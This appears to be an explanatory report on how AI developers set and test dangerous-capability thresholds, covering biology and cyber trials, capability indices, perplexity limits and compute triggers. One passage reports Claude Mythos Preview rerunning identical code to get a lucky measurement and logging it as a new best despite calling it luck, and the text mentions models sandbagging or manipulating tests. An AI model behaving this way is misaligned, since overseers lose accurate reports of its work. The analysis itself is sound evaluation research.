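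The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability, and during development as well if the capability is "Critical". The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a written argument that the risk is acceptable before the company releases a model that has reached a critical level. The table paraphrases the main thresholds.

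| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI ("High"), April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage | Gives novices meaningful help with a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
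| Cyber attack | No threshold in its main table | Removes bottlenecks to larger operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all of the company's researchers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Substantially speeds up AI progress compared with historical rates |

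Words like "significantly" and "meaningful" can be interpreted in many ways. In April 2026, Anthropic's second biology threshold covered models that "significantly help" expert-backed teams develop novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview acknowledged that, read literally, many models already did this just by making people more productive. Anthropic revised the threshold in May (Anthropic, 2026). The test is now whether a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. An unchanged model could therefore be over the threshold on a literal reading in April and under it in June.

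The AI research threshold is more exact. It is a doubling of the pace of progress, meaning that developers make as much progress in one year as would normally take two. If they normally get nine times as much out of their compute and methods each year, at the doubled pace they would get 81 times as much (9 × 9), not 18. Anthropic also requires that AI's contribution could plausibly explain much of the doubling.

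### From a threat to a decision

Getting from a possible harm to a decision takes roughly six steps.

1. **Threat model:** describe who might do the harm and how, for example a small group with science degrees making a known biological weapon.
2. **Bottlenecks:** find the steps that stop such people today.
3. **Proxy tests:** build safe tasks that need the same skills as those steps.
4. **Capability elicitation:** get the model's best performance on the tasks, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training.
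5. **Comparison:** see how the results compare with those of experts, or of novices who have only the internet.
6. **Judgement:** decide what the results imply about the original threat.

A mistake at any step can invalidate the conclusion. If the testers pick the wrong bottleneck, even an excellent score on it is weak evidence about the threat. The comparison in step 5 also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares a model's help in biology with that of 2023 tools, because comparing each model with the previous year's could show only a small improvement every time, even as the total help grew large.

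### Why the best result matters more than the average

An attacker can retry, add tools and keep the best result. A model that writes a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) on 3% of attempts has a low average score, but an attacker who tries 100 times will probably get one.

Pass@k assumes that the attacker can recognise success. That is easy with software, because the attacker can run the exploit and see whether it works. In biology, checking one plan could take weeks of laboratory work, so 100 plans of which three are sound may be of little use to a novice who can't tell which three. Pass@k is therefore closer to the right measure for cyber attacks than for biological ones.

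Testers try to imitate a determined user. For Mythos Preview's automated biology tests, Anthropic gave the model tools, revised the prompts after studying its failures, and tested some versions without safety training so that refusals would not lower the scores. It reported the highest score any version achieved on each test.

Even careful testers can underestimate a model's capabilities. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. While testing Mythos Preview, it found a bug that had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could take in. It reran the tests for Claude Opus 4.6, and the corrected scores didn't change its earlier conclusions. Outside testers also said their results for Mythos Preview were lower bounds, partly because its cyber performance was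 still rising when the model reached their limit on generated text.

A model may also do badly on purpose, and giving it more attempts would not fix this. Anthropic acknowledges that future models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

### One missing step can block the whole chain

Building a weapon or carrying out a cyber attack usually takes many steps, and someone who gets most of them right may still achieve nothing. One of Anthropic's biology trials shows how poorly an average score can reflect the outcome.

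Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, up to 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult published procedure. Graders checked 18 points where a mistake would make the whole procedure fail.

| Help available | Participants | Average number of fatal mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
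| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

People using Mythos Preview avoided fatal mistakes at 76% of the points on average, but none of them wrote a protocol that would have worked. Even the best protocol had two fatal mistakes. If each point independently had a 76% chance of being right, less than 1% of protocols would be flawless. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider an average below 1.8 mistakes notable. At an average of 1.8, the same calculation implies that 15% of protocols would be flawless, so most would still be unusable.

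The groups were small, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use its 16 hours, while the others had three. That may help explain why the newer Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5. Anthropic did find that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than six people who had only the internet.

The other results were similar. On another two-part biology task, Mythos Preview could do either part but not reliably both. More than a dozen experts rated how much help it gave on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Ten more participants tried to write a plan for a biological catastrophe, and graders judged no plan to be both heavily assisted by the model and likely to succeed.

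But people can fill in a missing step from elsewhere. A model that can do 17 of 18 steps may be no use to a novice but very useful to someone who already knows how to do the remaining one. So the same test result can mean little danger under one threat model and a lot under another.

### Why low scores settle more than high ones

Suppose an attack requires the ability to do task T. If a model can't do T even with the best elicitation, it can't carry out the attack alone, and testers can rule out that danger. If it can do T, testers have learned only that T is not the obstacle, and there may be others that no test covers.

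The table shows how this works with made-up numbers. Before the test, there is a 50% chance that the model is dangerous.

| | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test, good elicitation | 99% | 20% | 1% | 83% |
| Hard test, poor elicitation | 70% | 14% | 26% | 83% |
| Saturated test | 99% | 95% | 17% | 51% |

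A pass on a saturated test, which nearly every new model passes, raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 50% to 51%. Poor elicitation makes a fail weaker evidence of safety, since a dangerous model might have passed with a better prompt. Developers who want to reassure people therefore need good elicitation even more than those who want to raise an alarm.

Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks where Anthropic considered anything above 0.80 notable. Its predecessor scored 0.79 and 0.91. The tasks can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities, but a rise of 0.02 across the threshold on the first task doesn't show that the model became dangerous.

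Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview passed the threshold for known weapons, but applied the stronger safeguards anyway. It judged that the model did not pass the threshold for novel weapons, mainly because experts found its scientific judgement poor.

### The AI research decision for Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability, though Anthropic's policy did not require that restriction. Under the policy, the company had to decide whether the model could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

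Anthropic had previously ruled this out with a set of research tasks, such as making code run faster or training a small model efficiently. Mythos Preview beat the standard for eight hours of expert work on every task, and beat the standard for 40 hours on two thirds of them. Anthropic therefore stopped using the tasks to make this decision. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

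The main reason was what staff saw when they used the model at work. After Mythos Preview finished speeding up a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a favorable measurement by chance. It recorded an unusually fast run as a new best, although it had described such results as luck in its own notes. In another case, a user kept finding factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, even after asking it to check its facts.

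Such failures might not show up in a test with a clear right answer, which is a good reason to look at ordinary use. They are good evidence that the model couldn't replace a senior researcher, but weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because a tool with strange faults can still save a lot of time. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to double the pace without being able to do most of what senior researchers do.

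Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with the respondents, but it didn't do so.

In another survey, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, because experiments also need computing power and extra research effort brings diminishing returns. It estimated that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain about ten times as large. The calculation depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, which nobody knows precisely.

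Anthropic's capability index had also begun to rise faster, but after interviewing the people involved, the company attributed this to research done by humans. It admitted that it could not publish the details outsiders would need to check this explanation.

### A network takeover in 32 steps

Cyber attacks are easier to test realistically. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an AI agent must attack from start to finish without human help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in at least one of ten attempts.

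Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the usual score for these ranges is the average number of steps completed. That average can hide the most important result, which is whether the agent ever takes over the network. An agent that finishes all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, taking over the network each time, and stops after ten steps in the other seven averages 16.6 steps. An agent that always stops after 17 steps never takes over the network but has a higher average.

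AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. Epoch AI had to leave this result out of its index of cyber ability because AISI had not published the average number of steps.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The cyber ranges are also easier than many real targets. Anthropic notes that those used by its outside testers lacked features such as active defenders and proper security monitoring, so the results mainly indicate a danger to small, poorly defended networks.

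### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then build an exploit for it. Epoch AI looked at these two abilities separately and reached a different conclusion about each.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some commentators had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that this was because some comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and because several benchmarks were nearly saturated and couldn't show how far ahead the April version was.

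The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's partner access programme included up to $100 million in credits, so there was much more searching as well as a better model. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage was probably in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

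This matters for thresholds because an attack requires both finding flaws and building exploits. If models could already find plenty of flaws, building exploits was the bottleneck, and getting much better at it can greatly increase the danger even if models hardly improve at finding flaws.

An average can also exaggerate how broad an ability is. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 250 attempts to exploit flaws in part of the Firefox browser, starting from 50 categories of crash. Almost every success used the same two flaws, though an attacker may need only one. When Anthropic removed those two, the model still did better than its predecessors. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

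### Can novices do the laboratory work?

The most direct test of the basic biology threshold is to give novices a model and see what they can do. The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of this kind with 153 novices from June to August 2025. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other had only the internet. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that together stood in for a more dangerous procedure.

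The main outcome was completing the whole sequence, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was on a task that 68.8% of the AI group completed, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. In a later analysis of all the tasks together, the AI group's estimated success was about 1.4 times the internet group's, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

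So few people finished the procedure that even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about 30% of the time. But the results do show that the models of mid-2025 did not make the procedure easy for most novices.

Novices benefited much more in a separate trial by Scale AI and SecureBio, which used computer-based biology tasks. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without. On three of the four tests that allowed the comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The gap between the two trials is a good reason not to use written answers to measure laboratory skill. But the models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old, so that trial doesn't measure what today's models would add.

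### The decisions of November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says they are the same underlying model, with stronger cyber and biology safeguards on Fable. They therefore have the same abilities, and the safeguards determine who can use those abilities.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's biology results. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

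The time saved had nearly doubled, but feasibility remained low. If poor judgement is the bottleneck, the feasibility score matters more than the time saved. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted Anthropic to say what score would have changed it. He also doubted that these methods would catch a sudden improvement in advance.

The AI research decision was much more controversial. Anthropic judged in July that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold, and in September it reached the same judgement about Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Then METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranged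 from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

Anthropic's threshold is a factor of 2, in the middle of that range. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either direction, but it determines whether the threshold counts as crossed.

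METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argued from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Anthropic had told investors that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, the 5.2 system card still reported that the threshold had not been crossed, and Mowshowitz objected strongly.

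The wording partly supports the critics. Anthropic requires only that it "observe or expect" a doubling, and that AI plausibly explains much of it. A company that thinks it may meet the threshold very soon is close to expecting to. But METR's estimate covers tasks with clear answers, while the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole. If progress is slower on tasks without clear answers, the overall figure could be well below 2.

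OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month. Its separate biology filters limit what users can get from the model but don't lower the underlying ability that a capability threshold measures.

### What to do when the tests run out

Some evaluators think that tests will soon be unable to establish any upper limit on what the best models can do. Models pass new tests faster than people can write them, and hard tests are expensive. Just timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of work, and the best models might pass the tasks before the timing was finished.

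Anthropic partly agrees. It wrote in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two months later, it relied on such an assessment for Mythos Preview.

Expert judgement can use evidence no benchmark includes, such as whether a model notices that a week-long project has gone wrong. But the people judging often work for the company, which loses time and money if they decide the model has crossed the threshold. Outside reviewers partly address this problem. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore had little means of checking those conclusions.

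Others argue that developers should act before they are sure. The worse a missed danger is compared with a false alarm, the lower the chance of danger that should trigger safeguards. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is 99 times as bad as adding safeguards to a harmless one, a 1% chance of danger is enough to justify them. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology to an agent without definite evidence that the agent had reached the threshold. Anthropic had done much the same with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

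Precaution is easiest to defend when the response imposes little burden. Biology filters cost some money and sometimes block legitimate scientists, but the company can still sell the model. If Anthropic crosses its AI research threshold, its own plan calls for unusually ambitious security projects and comprehensive records of all critical AI development work. Its recommendations for the whole industry include protection against the most capable states. A false alarm about AI research would be much more disruptive, so the same rule gives a higher trigger, and the company has a stronger reason to wait for better evidence. As one solution, Anthropic suggests adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and require less.

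## Single-number indices and perplexity as triggers for action

An early threshold has to be easy to measure, and few things are easier to measure than a single number for each model. A company or regulator could act when the number passes a set value or starts to rise faster. The main candidates are an index fitted to many benchmarks, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the amount of computing used in training.

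### How a capability index works

Weak models all score near zero on a hard benchmark, and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one, so each benchmark can distinguish between models only for a short time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem by combining about 40 benchmarks into one scale that covered about 200 models. The research group Epoch AI publishes an ongoing version called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

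The method comes from the theory of exams. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 27%. With a steeper slope, scores rise from low to high over a narrower range of ability.

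The formula can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0, and every slope is 1.

1. Model A scores 27% on the easy benchmark, so its ability is −1.
2. Model B scores 88% on it, so its ability is 2.
3. Model B also scores 27% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3.
4. Model C takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its ability is 3.

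Model C is therefore four units above Model A. Real results never fit this neatly, so software looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Because the formula gives each model a single ability, the model with the higher ability has the higher expected score on every benchmark. If one model is better at chemistry and another at coding, the formula treats the difference as noise. This is a serious problem for anyone worried about one dangerous skill. If two of 40 equally weighted benchmarks test virology, a model that gains three units on those two and nothing elsewhere rises by only about 0.15 units overall.

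The scores also have wide margins of error. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and Claude Opus 5 a score of 161.6. A trigger set at 162 would apply to Fable 5 but not to Opus 5, even though Opus 5's score is well within Fable 5's interval. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so Fable 5's interval covers five or six months of progress.

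### Looking for a bend in the trend

An index can also show whether progress is speeding up. In simulations, Ho and colleagues reliably detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Anthropic began looking for such an acceleration with Mythos Preview. It used its own version of the index, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. That version's scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

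Anthropic kept only the models that had set a new high score. It fitted one straight line to the scores before a chosen break point and another to the scores after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was 1.86 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 and about 4.3 with the break at Opus 4.6, the model just before Mythos Preview.

The range is so wide because a late break leaves very few scores to fit. Suppose a company's index normally rises 15 points a year, and its new model arrives two months after the last one and scores eight points higher. The new slope is 48 points a year, 3.2 times the old one. If the new score could be wrong by three points either way, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to 4.4. If the company had finished the same model two months later, the ratio would have been 1.6.

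Anthropic was most uncertain about its choice of benchmarks, few of which were hard enough for Mythos Preview. It attributed the bend to human research, and pointed out that the slope always lags by one model generation. The rise up to Mythos Preview could reflect help from earlier models, but not what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors. Staff had also credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions, but closer inspection showed that these were smaller than they first thought, or different.

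Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on trend. Anthropic put it one point above the old line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. This is only weak evidence that the bend was a one-off, because Opus 4.7 was less capable and did not set a new high. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) puts the acceleration that METR reported in November at 1.9-fold on Anthropic's index, counted from October 2025.

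The cause of the bend is still in dispute. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's models had a similar bend in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and suggests that Anthropic got the same boost a year later. Epoch AI's public scores are consistent with a later bend at Anthropic, whose best score rose 14 points in the 14 months to August 2025 and 18 points in the next ten months. But a bend caused by reasoning training would look the same on the index as one caused by AI systems doing research, and Anthropic's threshold concerns only the second.

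### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers track a much simpler quantity, how well their models predict a huge body of text, and base shared safety standards on it. He argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to make such predictions.

The tester measures the model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to be a useful assistant. The tester gives it a text it has never seen and records the probability p it assigned to each actual next token. The average of −ln p is the loss, and e raised to the loss is the perplexity. A loss of 0.99 gives a perplexity of 2.7, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens.

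OpenAI published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of its own code that it had held out of training. The table combines values from The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) and the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) with Pachocki's forecast. The middle column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities.

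| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.904 | 40% | GPT-4o and o1 |
| 0.876 | 42% | GPT-4.5 |
| 0.76 | 47% | Models begin to solve open maths problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross the first limit until they met a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as developing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

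Loss has several advantages for this purpose. It falls smoothly, needs no graders or hand-written tasks, and can't reach a perfect score while any predictable pattern in the text remains unlearned. Developers also know it early, whereas an index needs results from the finished model. Lifland (2026) notes in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Anthropic has an internal model at 186.3 on its index, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4. A trigger based only on public releases would miss the stronger model.

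A smooth measure can still change quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

Choosing the limit is the harder problem. Pachocki admits he does not know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. As the dispute over emergent abilities showed, predicting a loss is much easier than predicting what a model with that loss can do. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where to stop and look for danger.

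### Similar losses, very different models

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for answers that score well.

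oaoage gives the examples from Kaplan's post. The losses are on OpenAI's scale, and the index is Anthropic's.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places but are 15.5 points apart on the index, about a year of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace. Loss can also rank models in the opposite order from the index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. The differences are smaller among Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

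The gap was largest in the years when reasoning models arrived. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Those two models are 27 points apart on Epoch AI's index.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 6.9 points a year with loss held fixed, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. At 6.9 points a year, three years under a limit would still add about as many points as separate GPT-4o from GPT-5.

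As Ivanov says, it is uncertain whether this carries over to the leading companies. The 6.9-point figure also comes from a period when no developer had a limit. Developers who could no longer improve pretraining would spend more on everything else, so the figure under a limit could be higher.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path", as quoted by The Rupture Brief. The concern is reasonable, because a model rewarded for high scores can learn to get them in ways its developers did not intend. But it is an argument against limiting only loss, and Pachocki also proposed "other measurements".

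### Different scales and easy tricks

Kaplan also points out that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves. Using the same test text would solve only part of this problem. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token.

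Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625. Only the second would break a lower limit of 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead gives both models the same score, and Ivanov made a similar adjustment. OpenAI's own curve may need adjusting too, because the company changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o.

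The last drawback is that companies could game the measure. They usually want their models to score well, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to make their models look worse at prediction than they are. Kaplan warns that a developer can move the number by changing the training data or the format of the test. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable even though its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z.

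A subtler version would be enough to avoid a limit. If a developer trained a model to give one token in 100 a probability of 1 in 20,000 instead of one half, its average loss would rise by about 0.09, for example from 0.66 to 0.75. Someone with access to the model could discover this by looking at its worst predictions, but a competitor who saw only the reported average could not.

Some suspected distortions may matter less. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that OpenAI's curve partly reflects a growing emphasis on code in training, but when Ivanov tested open models on web text, code and a mixed collection, the main result hardly changed.

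### Training compute as a legal trigger

Lawmakers have so far preferred to count the operations used in training. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, though the developer may argue otherwise. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

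A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a regulator can check the estimate against the developer's chips and electricity use. But compute is only an input, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount. Ho and colleagues estimate that reaching a given capability takes about a sixth as much compute each year. An ability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year. At that rate, better methods would offset the tenfold difference between the two laws' thresholds in about 15 months.

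Kaplan's reply suggests that this is already happening. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Those models would fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, but Anthropic would still be covered if any of its models exceeded that figure.

| | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
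|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer knows it | Roughly, before training | During pretraining | After testing the finished model |
| Reflects better methods | No | Only those used in pretraining | Yes |
| Reflects reinforcement learning | If the rule counts it | No | Yes |
| Comparable between companies | Yes, if they count alike | Only on a shared text, adjusted for tokens | Yes for a public index, but not for internal versions |

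Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting all the compute that a company spends on improving capabilities, rather than the compute used for each model. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than let companies relabel capabilities work as something else. This limit would cover reinforcement learning, which a trigger based on loss can miss, but someone would have to inspect how each company uses its chips.

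### Why no scale has equal units

The claim that AI is improving "twice as fast" has a clear meaning only if every unit of progress is the same size. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has such equal units. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that a rise from 130 to 140 on a capability index is the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160.

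The spacing between models on Epoch AI's index comes from the S-shaped curve in its formula. With a slope of 1, raising a benchmark score from 27% to 50% is worth one unit, and raising it from 50% to 88% is worth two. Another curve could fit the same results equally well and space the models differently. If each benchmark can have a differently shaped curve, the data determine only the order of the models.

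Loss has well-defined units, but Lewis compares it to human reaction time, because someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as intelligent. Time horizons have the same problem. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's was 719. If every additional minute represented the same gain in capability, that one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On Epoch AI's index, the same update gained five points, about four months of progress.

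Whether a trigger based on acceleration is met can depend on the scale of the index. Suppose an index stands at 10, 20 and 40 in three successive years. The yearly gain doubles from 10 to 20. On a logarithmic scale the two gains are equal, so the acceleration disappears, although the models and their order are unchanged. Anthropic's definition of a doubled pace, two years of progress in one, has the same problem. Applying it requires extending the old trend to estimate where two years would have led, and the estimate depends on the scale on which the trend is assumed to be a straight line.

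A fixed cut-off is safer in this respect. The models above 20 on the first scale are exactly the models above the logarithm of 20 on the second, so a trigger at a set level requires only that the models be ranked correctly.

Lewis also suspects that new tests explain part of the acceleration in 2024. Many benchmarks from that time tested mathematics, coding and long reasoning, which suited the new reasoning models, and benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive and grants that a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same. A bend that remains on several scales and with different sets of benchmarks is therefore still worth explaining.

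### Prompting closer tests or deciding the outcome

These numbers could be used to trigger an investigation or to determine what a company has to do. Much larger errors are tolerable in the first use. By the rule for unequal costs, if a missed danger costs 1,000 units, closer tests that cost 1 unit are worth running at a 0.1% chance of danger, but halting a project at a cost of 500 units is worthwhile only if the chance is above 33%.

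Anthropic designed its slope analysis to determine whether further investigation is needed. If capabilities are not accelerating, AI can't be causing an acceleration, so there is nothing more to investigate. If they are accelerating, the company has to find out why. The EU's compute threshold is similar, since a developer above it can still argue that its model is not a systemic risk.

Pachocki's limit would force a developer that reached it to stop until the monitoring milestone was met. GPT-4.5 and o3 show that a limit on loss alone could be a very bad way to choose between models. Loss would be useful immediately as a reason to look closer at a model. Mowshowitz argues that companies' losses don't have to be comparable at first, because the change from one model to the next within a company matters most.

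Several triggers would work better than one, provided that any of them can start the closer tests. The index would have shown o1's jump when the loss did not change, and averaging the two would have made that jump look smaller. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and also raises the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies. Outsiders are needed even if a trigger only starts an investigation, because a company that computes its own number on private code can also prevent the investigation from starting.

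Tests for particular dangers should run whether or not any of these numbers has changed. The model with the large gain in virology rose by only 0.15 units on the index, and it may not have used more compute or reached a lower loss on computer code.

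## When the average does predict the outcome

Averages remain popular partly because a model with a higher average on one test usually does better on other tests too, even on unfamiliar data. Where that holds, a buyer can reasonably pick the model with the highest average and worry less about how its errors are distributed.

### Accuracy on the line

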